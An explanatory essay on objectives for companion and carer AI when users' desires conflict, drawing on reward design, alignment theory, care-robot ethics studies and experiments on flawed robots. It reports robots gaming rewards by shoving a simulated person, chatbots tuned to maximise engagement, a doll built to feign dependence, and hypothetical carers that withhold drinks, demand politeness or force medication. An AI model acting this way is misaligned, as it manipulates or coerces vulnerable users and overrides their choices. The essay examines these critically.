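# Specifying objectives for companion and carer AI when human desires conflict

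## What are companion and carer AI, and what does it mean to give one an objective?

Companion AI is a chatbot or robot that people build or use for ongoing social and emotional company. Carer AI is a robot or software system that helps look after a person who is old, ill or disabled. Both fall under affective AI, a looser term for systems that read, express or respond to human emotion. People often want conflicting things from these systems, such as protection and freedom, ready agreement and independent judgment, or comfort now and a good life later. Whoever builds the system still has to specify which outcomes or actions count as better, and that specification, whether a formula, a learned score or a written text, is the system's objective.

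This difficulty predates the products. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) summarises a forum at the University of Oxford where computer and social scientists discussed software agents and robots that would stay with an "owner" for years and learn that person's habits and wishes. Participants listed features a good companion might have. It should tightly control its responses to suit its owner, but stand firm against her when her interest requires it. It should be both predictable and witty. Peltu and Wilks remark that many of these qualities are extremely difficult even for humans.

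### Present-day systems and their users

Replika and Character.ai are clear examples of companion AI. They let a person talk, often over a long period, with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, lists both among the products that attract millions of users.

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes an example of carer AI. Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury, shares a New Hampshire apartment with his wife and a wheeled Stretch 4 robot. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room. It asks whether he wants to exercise, plays a workout video if he agrees, and reminds him to eat lunch or drink water.

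Reading emotion can also be a system's only task. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a robot at a community centre in Hefei that analyses older people's facial expressions, eyes, small body movements and physiological signals to produce a report on each person's mental state.

Some devices are both companion and carer. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes Hyodol, a cuddly talking doll that reminds its user to take her medication and tells her it loves her.

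Estimates of how many people use companion AI depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports 27%, but the centre counted "social, emotional and personal purposes" together and surveyed only adults who use the internet. The gap therefore does not show growth between Pew's survey in February and the centre's in May. Pew's 4% is the closer measure of companionship in the strict sense.

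Older people are also less likely to use chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), only 20% of people aged 65 and over use a chatbot even to search for information, compared with 54% of those under 30. Robots that do care work are rarer than chatbots. Hyodol's maker says about 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea, and ABC News calls the helpful, lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream". When older people do have such a device, someone else has often chosen it. One woman in The Star's report got her doll from a municipality, and Brenda Marquis, rather than Brian, wrote to the robotics laboratory.

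### Three ways to give a system an objective

The most direct way to give an AI an objective is to write a reward function by hand, which is a formula that assigns a number to each situation or action. In reinforcement learning, the system then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that make the total of those numbers large.

Robot-assisted dressing shows how this can go wrong. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to put a hospital gown or a T-shirt on a simulated person. They started from a reward that earlier researchers had designed for a figure dressing itself. Under that reward, the robots made progress with the sleeve by stretching the garment against the person's neck or shoving her, so the team added a penalty for force on her body. The reward was now a weighted sum of terms for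 progress, cloth stretching, force and awkward posture, among others. With a heavy force penalty, robot and person avoided contact and the dressing failed, while with a light one the dressing succeeded but was unsafe. The team solved this by training with a light penalty first and raising it afterwards. They had to find the weights by experiment, because the formula doesn't determine how much force is acceptable to get a sleeve on.

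A designer can also write the person's wishes into the formula. *Assistive Gym* (2019), a simulator for care robots, adds a reward for satisfying human preferences to the reward for completing the task. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) does the same for simulated feeding, tooth brushing and bed baths. Its simulated person prefers certain ranges of force and speed and dislikes repeated poking. Each preference has a weight, and together they account for 40% to 50% of the maximum reward the robot can earn in one step. Setting that share is a value judgement, made in advance, about how much the manner of feeding matters compared with getting the food to the mouth.

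A formula for good company is much harder to write, because no sensor measures it. The alternative is to learn the reward from people's choices or ratings. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did this for Chai, a companion app, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. In their basic version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. They trained a separate reward model on millions of such cases to estimate how likely a new reply was to count as good. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, the average conversation grew by up to 70%.

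Nie and colleagues rely mainly on ratings for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators see two replies and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and treats the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two replies have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible, and a further round of training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring replies. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Seven of the eight new models that Meta released this way raised engagement in week-long tests.

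Both teams say openly that engagement is the goal, though the method does not require it. Annotators could instead pick the reply that is more likely to do the user good, if they could tell which one that was. But the score can only reflect what raters and users have expressed. A user's reply gets the same label whether she writes back because she is enjoying herself or because she cannot stop.

The third way is to write principles in ordinary language and use the text in training. In constitutional AI, the best-known version, a model checks draft replies against the written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists the method alongside human feedback among the techniques that have made AI systems easier to control and use. Written principles can cover things that no force sensor registers, such as a person's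 dignity or her long-term good, but they are vague. For example, "Respect her autonomy and keep her safe" doesn't specify what to do when the two conflict.

Much of this work assumes that a person's wants are unified and stable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds that methods that infer a reward from behaviour and methods that learn from human feedback both assume that a single objective can represent human preferences and that its authority does not change over time. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) object that preferences are neither stable nor fixed in advance, and that long contact with an AI system can change them.

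### What should the objective follow?

Even if the technical side worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide which facts about a person the objective should capture. In an invented case, Ruth is 82 and lives alone with a carer robot. She wants to go out alone, but she also does not want to fall.

One icy January morning, Ruth tells the robot to open the front door because she is going to the shop. On most icy mornings this winter, she has turned back at the step. She does not know that her new tablets make her unsteady for two hours after breakfast. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow, and what the robot does can depend on which one it follows.

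| The robot follows Ruth's... | Meaning | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It does what she tells it to do. | It opens the door and leaves it open, since she did not mention closing it. |
| Expressed intentions | It does what she means. | It opens the door, hands her the keys and her stick, and shuts the door behind her. |
| Revealed preferences | It does what her behaviour shows that she prefers. | It puts the kettle on, because she usually turns back. |
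| Informed preferences | It does what she would want if she were rational and informed. | It explains about the tablets and gets her coat ready for eleven o'clock. |
| Interests | It does what is objectively best for her. | It opens the door only on condition that it walks beside her. |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this. | If her society lets adults take risks with their own bodies, it warns her once about the ice and opens the door. |

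Gabriel finds a problem with every row of the table. Literal obedience can be disastrous, as in the story of King Midas. Following intentions is better, but a person can intend something foolish or harmful. Behaviour is ambiguous because different wants can lead to the same actions. Ruth may retreat from the step because she likes her kitchen or because her neighbours never clear the path. People who have had little also learn to want less, so a robot that follows their behaviour may reinforce the limits they have adapted to. Relying on informed preferences avoids mistakes of fact, but a perfectly informed person can still want to harm herself. It also requires the designer to correct the wants Ruth shows, and to justify that correction.

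Basing the objective on Ruth's interests, or "what is best for her", still leaves the designer to resolve the conflict. People broadly agree on what makes a life go well, which makes interests seem a firmer basis, but Gabriel's list of the goods involved includes both physical security and autonomy, and in Ruth's case these two conflict.

He prefers principles that combine several rows, for example by letting the person direct the system within limits. He thinks designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and don't first have to discover the true moral theory. That seems right, but it leaves open what Ruth's robot should do. A more recent position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), rejects aggregated human preferences as a target and proposes competence subject to a fixed floor of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.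 This floor would stop the robot from lying to Ruth about the weather but would not determine whether she goes out, because an honest and lawful robot could do almost anything in the table.

### Five kinds of conflict

"Conflicting desires" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

Ruth's case appears to be a trade-off between freedom and safety. Both matter to her, and more of one usually means less of the other. A compromise makes sense here, such as a shorter route or a walk after the ice has melted. The dressing robot faced the same kind of trade-off between progress and gentleness.

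A person can also have a desire that she would rather not have. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Kirk and colleagues open with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot character, talked to it for hours without a break and described himself as becoming addicted. If he wanted another hour and also wanted to stop wanting it, the system's designer would have to decide which of the two wants to treat as his, because half an hour would not be a compromise between two things he values.

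A person's present and later desires can conflict without any such self-criticism. A man can eat cake and regret it later without wanting to lose his taste for it. One participant in the forum that Peltu and Wilks summarised imagined a companion that would hold its owner to a diet or a full course of antibiotics. He also warned that a companion that always puts the long term first could make its owner's life less spontaneous and worse.

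Other conflicts are between people. Ruth may be clear about what she wants and still be at odds with her daughter, who would have to leave work to nurse her if she broke a hip. A nurse in The Star's report had seen the Hyodol doll ease depression but worried that families might visit less once they felt a device was looking after their parents. A robot in a care home must serve many residents at once. These cases raise questions of fairness that we cannot answer just by understanding one person's mind better.

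Finally, granting one want can defeat another. Hyodol's maker designed the doll to love its users "unconditionally" and to seem dependent on them, because many older people feel empty once nobody needs them. When its user comes home, the doll says that it has waited for her all day. The doll's reliability guarantees her a warm greeting but defeats any wish to be missed for her own sake, because a greeting that every owner always gets is no sign that anyone missed her.

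Ruth's trade-off can become a conflict of this kind, depending on why she wants to go out alone. If she wants exercise and fresh air, the robot can walk beside her and she loses very little. If she wants an hour with nobody minding her, she can't have it while a robot follows ten steps behind, watching for a stumble.

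## What should a carer AI do when safety and freedom conflict?

The European research project ACCOMPANY faced Ruth's problem when it adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, as a home companion for frail older people who live alone. The robot could fetch things, remind its user of appointments, track her location and detect falls. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) sets out six values that the design of such a robot should promote.

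| Value | Meaning | How a robot might serve it for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Being able to set her own goals and choose how to pursue them | It opens the door when she decides to go out. |
| Independence | Being able to act on her choices without other people's permission, help or money | It carries the shopping, so she need not ask a neighbour. |
| Enablement | Having the means to carry out her goals and choices | It does leg exercises with her, so that she stays strong enough to walk to the shop. |
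| Safety | Being able to avoid pain or harm easily | It warns her about the ice. |
| Privacy | Being able to pursue her goals unobserved | It does not tell her daughter where she went. |
| Social connectedness | Having regular contact with friends and family, and safe access to strangers she chooses to meet | It sets up a video call with an old friend. |

Autonomy is easy to confuse with independence, but a person can have autonomy while depending on others. A man who chooses to be a sailor has chosen his own life, even if he needs a shipping company to hire him. Ruth can likewise run her own life while needing a lot of help.

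### Why autonomy comes first

Sorell and Draper normally give autonomy priority when it conflicts with other values, such as safety. They start from how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but she can't decide whom he sees. Giving an older man less freedom would be justified only if old age made him less able to run his life. Stiff joints and a poor memory are not enough, because younger adults who are injured or forgetful still make their own decisions. An older person of sound mind therefore keeps the same freedom, including the freedom to make mistakes and take the consequences.

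A carer robot that generally puts freedom ahead of safety should still refuse to help a user kill herself. Sorell and Draper discuss a case from earlier work by Sharkey and Sharkey, in which a user on a high balcony orders a lifting robot to drop her over the side. They justify refusing without ranking safety above freedom. They argue that a robot could not normally tell whether the user was competent to make the request and whether it was truly her own. Death and medical emergencies also end or interrupt a person's ability to choose, so a human helper who cared about the user's autonomy would step in too.

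A robot that lacks the competence to assess a suicidal request also cannot assess an ordinary one, such as Ruth's wish for a walk. But a mistake about the suicidal request could do more harm, so the robot's ignorance can justify a refusal only when the possible harm is grave.

For lesser harms, Sorell and Draper want the robot to defer to the person. If an older person prefers a week of bruises to staying in her chair or using a walker, the robot should let her get up. Perhaps she should even be able to switch off its reminders to use the walker. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they want a high threshold for interfering because an overcautious robot could leave a frail person with no real choices.

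This rule sorts harms only by how bad they are, but the decision about Ruth's walk also depends on how likely each harm is. Most walks on ice end without harm, a few end with a bruise and very few end with a broken hip. If the robot considers the worst that could happen, it will keep her indoors all year, but if it considers only the usual result, it will let her do almost anything. A designer has to decide how likely a serious injury must be before the robot interferes, and the framework doesn't give a threshold.

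### Dementia, other people and lost freedom

Sorell and Draper restrict their framework to people with the legal capacity to make decisions about matters such as their welfare, contracts and wills. That excludes many people whose families want a carer robot for them. Brian Marquis, the New Hampshire man whose robot offers him workouts, has dementia. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, finds that the literature on care robots does not make clear how far people with severe mental impairment can exercise autonomy. Li gives the example of a robot that stops its user from leaving a building. If the user cannot judge the danger, letting the robot decide may support his autonomy in one respect, but it also prevents him from deciding freely.

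A decision to reverse the order of values should depend on a person's capacity for each choice at the time she makes it, rather than on a diagnosis alone. Someone with early dementia may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide whether to have a bath, and she may think more clearly in the morning than in the evening. But on Sorell and Draper's account of the balcony, a robot can't assess her capacity, so people who know her would have to do so and set the robot accordingly. They might let her decide whether to exercise but require a person to go with her after dark. The robot would then repeat their mistakes, and an anxious relative could use the settings to remove choices she is still able to make.

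Risks to other people are simpler in principle. Sorell and Draper base Ruth's freedom on the freedom of other adults, who are not free to flood the flat downstairs. In their example, a robot connected to flood sensors cuts off the water and then asks the user what she wants done next, which limits the damage and leaves the remaining decisions to her.

The burden on carers is harder to address. Sorell and Draper consider the objection that people who depend heavily on others should have less freedom to risk injuries that would make them more dependent. They reply that the question doesn't arise for the project's robot, which is for people with only moderate disabilities, and that in general the burden of proof lies with the carers. This reply is weak because a single fall can make a moderately frail person heavily dependent.

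Some choices also take away freedom a person would otherwise have later. A stroke patient who refuses her exercises may never regain the use of her arm. Sorell and Draper think a robot may decline to do things that its user could reasonably do for herself, and suggest settling this with her when the robot arrives. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, go further, concluding that it can be right to limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term.

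That argument is strong when a choice would soon leave someone unable to choose much, but it needs a limit. Almost all health advice, from eating less salt to avoiding icy pavements, protects later freedom, so a robot that applied the argument everywhere would in effect put safety first. The same reasoning can also favour taking risks, because if Ruth stays indoors all winter, she may no longer be strong enough to go out in spring.

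### What older people and their carers said

In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016), Draper and Sorell tested their framework against the views of the people it was meant for. The project held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Nine groups consisted of older people, six of informal carers such as relatives and friends, and six of paid carers. The researchers gave participants four stories about people who live with a Care-O-bot, without presenting the six values to them.

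Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she moves about. She ignores the robot's suggestions to walk to the window, has it fetch her drinks, and tells the nurse that she is moving more. Frank, 89, has one friend left to talk to about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to persuade him to join an online forum. Nina, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since a stroke, so the robot refuses to help her until she says please.

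Louis, 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. After one fall, he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law took turns sitting with him for days. They have taken away his walking sticks so he has to use a frame. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and to block the poker site where he often loses money. Louis says the money is his and he doesn't want them rushing round after every fall, because he can usually get himself up.

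Participants mostly looked for a way to reconcile the two sides. The older people favoured compromise. One suggested letting Frank try the forum and dropping the idea if he disliked it. If no compromise could be found, they tended to think the older person's wish should prevail. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might eventually have to give in. Paid carers spoke of negotiation, for instance over when Marie walks, but were less willing to concede. One would have told Louis that without the alerts "we can't support you staying at home any more". That is closer to an ultimatum than a negotiation, and a man who needs help to stay at home can't easily refuse it.

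All three kinds of group agreed that age alone is no reason to take decisions away from people. They generally ranked autonomy above the other values, except after a fall, when the predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help even if its user had told it not to. The groups usually proposed delaying the call to give Louis time to get up. He could choose whom the robot calls and, within narrow limits, how long it waits, but he couldn't switch the alert off. One paid carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot.

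The delay fits Louis's reasons better than his instruction does. He objects to fuss over falls he can recover from, and that objection doesn't apply to lying on a cold floor for hours. A robot that asked why he wanted no alerts could find a setting that served both him and his daughters-in-law. This approach would fail only with someone who wanted nobody to come under any circumstances.

Participants were much less comfortable with a robot that pressures its user. Some feared that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her drinks until she walked to the kitchen. Others disliked that the robot could keep reminding her indefinitely. Draper and Sorell agree that wearing a person down until she complies is coercion, whereas persuasion gives her reasons she can accept or reject.

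Many participants also doubted that a robot could persuade anyone, and wanted a person to do it instead. They were judging a robot with very limited conversational ability. A robot with a current language model can answer Marie's objections one by one, which makes real persuasion more feasible but also gives the robot more ways to wear her down.

After these discussions, Draper and Sorell conceded that safety may matter more than they had supposed. The groups cannot show how common any view is among older people. Most participants came from the project's own user panels, and the researchers wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between their six values. Participants were also responding to imagined situations, and people who have lived with a robot for a year might feel differently about its alerts and reminders.

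### Agreements made in advance

Some participants resolved the conflicts by assuming that the user had accepted certain rules when the robot arrived. One Dutch participant reasoned that if Marie chose to have the robot in her home, she must also accept what it does. Draper and Sorell turn this idea into a procedure. Before installing the robot, the provider explains what it can do, asks the older person which functions would be useful to her, and tells her how she can refuse to cooperate with it. She might live with it for a trial period, then without it for a while, so that she knows what she is choosing. She can normally stop it from sharing data with particular people.

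If she then keeps ignoring the exercises she agreed to, the robot doesn't push harder. The provider arranges a conversation about whether she still wants it, and she may decide to cooperate, change the agreement or give the robot up.

An agreement could also record how much each value matters to the individual. *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* describes a small test by Poulsen and Burmeister, who showed four experts how a robot would act in the same situation for people with different priorities. When the person cared most about autonomy, the request for help came later. Three of the experts judged the robot's care to be sensitive to the person's values. This makes the approach plausible, but it doesn't show that older people would be content with the result.

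Agreements also have weaknesses. One older participant in Britain said she assumed nobody had told Marie to accept the robot or go into a care home. If someone had, Marie's signature would be weak evidence of what she wanted. People also change their minds. If Ruth agreed to fall alerts in June and wants them off in January, the provider must decide whether her earlier choice still binds her.

### Relatives, paid carers and whoever owns the robot

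Jenkins and Draper use the same focus groups to show that older people and their carers can want very different things, though engineers sometimes describe carer robots as helping both, as if they were one group. When discussing Louis's poker, some participants said that he was in charge of his own money. Some paid carers suspected that relatives who stopped him would be protecting their inheritance. Older participants defended the relatives, arguing that children have to deal with the consequences if a parent runs into debt.

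Jenkins and Draper side with the relatives, arguing that a relatively trivial interest in gambling for leisure should yield to a carer's interest in not inheriting debts. However, Louis might not agree that his evening game is trivial, and an AI whose objective ranked his interests for him would settle the dispute before he could give his view.

Carers also disagree with each other. A relative might give an older man a drink to help him sleep, and leave a nurse to deal with the effects on his health. A robot that reports the drink shifts power from the relative to the nurse. Participants generally wanted medical staff to decide about Louis's sticks, and several thought his sons should deal with the gambling, although his daughters-in-law did much of the caring.

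Monitoring produces some of the sharpest disagreements. A robot can record whether a person walks, takes her medicine or falls, and report this to a nurse, a relative or both. To the researchers' surprise, the older people's groups were the most open to such monitoring, even though they would be the ones monitored. Some of them still called it unethical or compared it to Big Brother. Participants found it more acceptable to share information with nurses than with family. One older participant thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should hear about falls from which he couldn't get up, but not about anything "too personal".

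Paid carers had their own reasons to be wary. One said that others could program a robot in a client's home "to turn against me". Jenkins and Draper think it is legitimate to use a robot to detect neglect or abuse, but warn that doing so could undermine an older person's trust in a good carer. Relatives might also resent a robot that takes over what they used to do, and withdraw their own care.

A robot can't easily be a trusted companion if it passes on what it learns. Jenkins and Draper put the robot's safety role ahead of its role as a companion, but they look for gentler ways to monitor the older person. She could decide in advance who sees which information, or a nurse could go through the robot's record with her so that nobody discusses her behind her back.

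It therefore matters who controls the robot's settings. If each household can program its own robot, the robot can suit the person it looks after, but a domineering relative can also take control of it. If the manufacturer fixes the settings, neither the relative nor the older person can change them.

Many people think the answer depends on who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll about two patients by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, and her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack, 42, is severely obese and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke, and he orders junk food against medical advice. Respondents said how often the robot should obey each patient, both when the patient owned it and when someone else did.

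The poll drew 325 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said that a robot belonging to the patient should obey at least some of the time. Fewer than half said this when someone else owned the robot. Almost half of those who thought the patient's own robot should always obey switched to "never" when it belonged to someone else. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. In their comments, some defended the patient's right to use her property as she liked, and others put her health first. One proposed a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys.

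These percentages do not describe the general public. Robohub does not report how the initiative found its respondents, and opt-in polls tend to attract people with a strong interest in the subject. The change in individual answers is better evidence because it compares the same people's answers to both versions. But seeing the two versions side by side may have encouraged respondents to treat ownership as important.

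If designers followed the majority in this poll, people with less money would have less freedom. Someone who buys a robot could order whisky from it, while someone with the same illness and a robot from the local council could not. Older people would often be restricted in this way, since someone else tends to provide their devices. Owning a robot does not give anyone authority over the person who lives with it, though an owner may fairly decide what the robot is for and take it back if nobody uses it.

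### Robots that override a refusal

A robot that calls for help may go against a person's wishes, but it doesn't use physical force. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied a more extreme case, forced medication. They first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, whose worries about nursing robots centred on autonomy and trust. They then ran four experiments with 2,150 participants in total, who read a story in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate a patient by force. The nurse is either a human or an advanced robot, and either obeys the order or respects the patient's refusal.

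Participants were more accepting of nurses, whether human or robot, who respected a patient's refusal of medication. They judged forced medication more harshly when a robot carried it out. According to the summary in the University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?*, they accepted force from the human nurse but not from the robot.

Laakasuo and colleagues tested several possible explanations for this pattern by describing the nurse as competent or incompetent, having the patient live or die afterwards, and replacing the human supervisor with an automated one. The pattern held each time. They also cite a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people generally rejected a care robot violating a patient's autonomy, although their ratings varied with the patient's condition and with whether the robot repeated a request or used force.

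*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the story without force. Its 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a human or robot carer whose patient refuses medication. The carer explains either the benefits of taking it or the dangers of not taking it, and then either accepts the refusal or doesn't. Participants found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal. They also saw the carer who respected it as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than the one who put the patient's health first.

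If that result is reliable, people want conflicting things from a carer robot even when they judge someone else's care. They approve of the robot that gives way but place more trust in the one that doesn't. The evidence on trust is mixed, though. Soares and colleagues note that Laakasuo's team found no difference in trust between nurses who obeyed the order and nurses who refused it. The participants in *Ethics 4.0* were 39 years old on average, and only 11.5% said they had ever needed care at home, so their answers show how onlookers judge a carer robot. Patients may judge it differently.

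In the experiments, people objected when a robot overrode a refusal of medicine, but focus group participants wanted a robot to override Louis's refusal of alerts. The responses probably differed because of what the robot does in each case. Forcing medicine on someone invades her body, and refusing to bring her a drink uses her dependence against her. Calling a relative does neither, and it brings in a human who can talk to her and decide what to do next.

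### The right to take risks and the duty to protect

An older person with capacity has a right to take risks under the argument from equal treatment. Sorell and Draper add that she needs to learn what she can still manage, and they value privacy partly because it lets her do this unobserved. Some people in the focus groups also objected to interference with a lifelong habit, even a harmful one, because they saw it as an attempt to change what someone was like.

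Carers can reply that even if people have a right to take risks, carers still have a duty to help when things go wrong. Participants found it incongruous that a robot could be in the room with a man on the floor and not call anyone. Draper and Sorell also argue that people who rely on others' goodwill have a reason not to need help unnecessarily, and that this reason arguably grows as they become more dependent. For example, Louis's daughters-in-law gave up days to nurse him after a fall he had wanted to keep to himself.

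When a person has capacity, a robot can respect much of both the right to take risks and the duty to protect. Locking Ruth's front door would take the decision away from her, so the right to take risks rules it out. But the robot can help her decide by telling her that her new tablets make her unsteady, and it can send an alert if she has been on the ground for ten minutes. Neither prevents her walk, and together they go a long way towards meeting the duty to protect.

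If Ruth wants an hour with nobody minding her, the alert still prevents that, because a robot or sensor must watch her to detect a fall. Draper and Sorell suggest that users might be able to suspend monitoring for short, clearly defined periods. This would give Ruth the freedom she wanted, but if she fell and could not call for help, the robot would not know until the hour was over.

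## Do people want a companion that makes mistakes or one that never does?

Ruth needs her fall alert to work every time, but she might not enjoy spending her evenings with a companion that never makes mistakes. Biswas and Murray, who built robot companions at the University of Lincoln, argue that engineers who aim for perfect recall and repeatable actions make their robots less like people. Other researchers have found that people lose confidence in machines that make mistakes. Both could be right, because a mistake about Ruth's tablets matters far more than one about her favourite colour.

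### Why a mistake might be endearing

The idea that mistakes can be attractive comes from research on people. In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) played students recordings of a quiz contestant who, in some versions, spilled coffee on himself. The spill made a brilliant contestant more likeable and a mediocre one less likeable. A common explanation is that a small blunder makes an impressive person seem more approachable. If so, small mistakes might also make a machine with a perfect memory more likeable.

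Jones (1987), in *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, replaced the coffee with a mishap at a computer and compared contestants at three levels of ability. People favoured incompetent and competent contestants who blundered, but not superior ones. This is almost the opposite of the 1966 result, so a designer can't infer from these studies whether people would like a nearly perfect machine more if it blundered.

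Biswas and Murray tested the idea in four experiments over three years, using three robots with flaws modelled on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of human thinking.

The first robot, ERWIN, was a mechanical head that could look happy, sad or surprised. Thirty people met it three times, at least a week apart. At the first meeting, it asked for their names, hobbies and favourite things. It remembered these correctly at one of the later meetings and got them wrong at the other. It might greet someone as Dave, insist that this was the name it had heard last time, and then suggest that it must have met someone similar-looking. Half the participants met the forgetful version first. An experimenter controlled the robot remotely, so every mistake was deliberate. Participants rated each meeting on eleven questions, from 1 to 10. The average total score was 88 for the forgetful version and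 48 for the accurate one.

The result was much weaker for MyKeepon, a small dancing toy. The accurate version jumped as many times as a person clapped. The flawed version miscounted, overreacted to the outcome and sometimes stopped responding. The flawed version scored 55 over 14 questions and the accurate one 52, a difference of about a fifth of a point per question. Biswas and Murray describe the order of the two meetings inconsistently, so some of the difference may come from people getting used to the toy.

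The third robot, MARC, was a 3D-printed humanoid that talked with 70 people for about ten minutes at a time. Thirty people met every version. The other forty were in four groups of ten, and each group met a single version three times. These are the average ratings from the groups of ten, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version of MARC | Comfort | Liking for the experience | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
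| Plain | 3.41 | 4.10 | 3.75 |
| Forgets or confuses what people told it | 5.42 | 5.17 | 5.34 |
| Stays overjoyed or gloomy, whatever the person says | 5.23 | 5.12 | 4.57 |
| Insists that it is right and the person is wrong | 5.58 | 5.14 | 5.00 |

In the last experiment, MARC played rock-paper-scissors with 45 people, 15 for each of three versions of the robot, again over three sessions. The plain version only announced who had won. The boastful version bragged when it won, and when it lost it claimed it had not been ready or accused the player of cheating. The humorous version joked about winning and losing. Players rated the boastful and humorous versions above the plain one. The plain version's average rating fell from 21.75 in the first session to 14.76 in the third, while the boastful version's fell only from 23.34 to 20.33.

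In *To Err Is Robot*, Mirnig and colleagues (2017) also found that people liked a faulty robot better than a flawless one, although its faults did not make it seem more human.

### What the robots' ratings measured

People may have preferred MARC's flawed versions because those versions were better company in other ways. In conversation, the plain robot answered "Okay" or "That is great" and changed the subject, while the flawed versions gave opinions and let people reply. The experiment with ERWIN had a milder form of the same problem, since disputing a person's name takes longer than getting it right.

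Players preferred the humorous version of MARC to the plain robot, and what set it apart was joking about a lost game, which is not an error. So it seems a robot can appeal to people by showing some personality, without making mistakes.

The questions also favoured entertaining robots. One question for ERWIN's visitors was how often it had made them chuckle. In the game, players who met the plain MARC gave higher ratings for pleasure and satisfaction, while those who met the boastful one gave higher ratings for enjoyment and entertainment. On a ten-minute visit, people may want entertainment most. Someone who lives with a robot for years might come to value satisfaction more, and might tire of being accused of cheating.

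All three robots date from before modern language models, and the evidence on chatbots gives less support for companions that make mistakes. *Beyond Words* (2025), which studies chatbots that type like humans, lists making mistakes among the traits whose effects are not yet established. Most of the earlier studies it reviews found that typing errors made a chatbot seem less human and less socially present. But in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), people who read text from language models saw grammatical and factual errors as signs of humanity. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that users sometimes dislike human-like text, so errors may not make a chatbot more appealing even if they do make it seem human.

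### Why people want a machine not to err

The best-known evidence on the other side is about forecasting, not companionship. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch an algorithm make predictions, then asked everyone whether to stake money on the algorithm or on a human. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

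Salem and colleagues (2015) found in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* that people rated a home robot as less trustworthy after it had made errors, but that the errors had little effect on whether they followed its odd requests. Biswas and Murray cite an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which participants trusted a faulty robot even in an emergency. These findings are a strong reason to make carer robots reliable, because users who have noticed a robot's faults may still do as it says.

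When users of companion AI complain about errors, they are often complaining about the relationship. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for users of Replika, written between March 2017 and January 2021. They sorted the posts and comments by keyword into functional errors, language errors, failures to understand context, lost memory or progress, and language of intimacy. About half contained words of intimacy, such as "I love" or "relationship". "Scripted" appeared 1,378 times and "forgot" 417 times. Vidler and Middleweek conclude that bugs hurt users emotionally and reduce their feelings of intimacy.

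Their method is better at finding disappointment than affection for a flaw. A search for words such as "broken" and "glitch" will miss posts by users who were charmed by an odd reply and never thought of it as a fault. The posts also predate the use of large language models in Replika, so the errors were probably cruder than those of current companions.

More recent users also describe how much they value being remembered. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of companion and role-play apps about memory. One said that when a character remembered something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person". Another praised a companion that asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried. These users did not find it unnatural that a machine remembered such details. Eight people can't show how common the view is, but their accounts are some evidence against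 the idea that perfect recall makes a companion hard to relate to.

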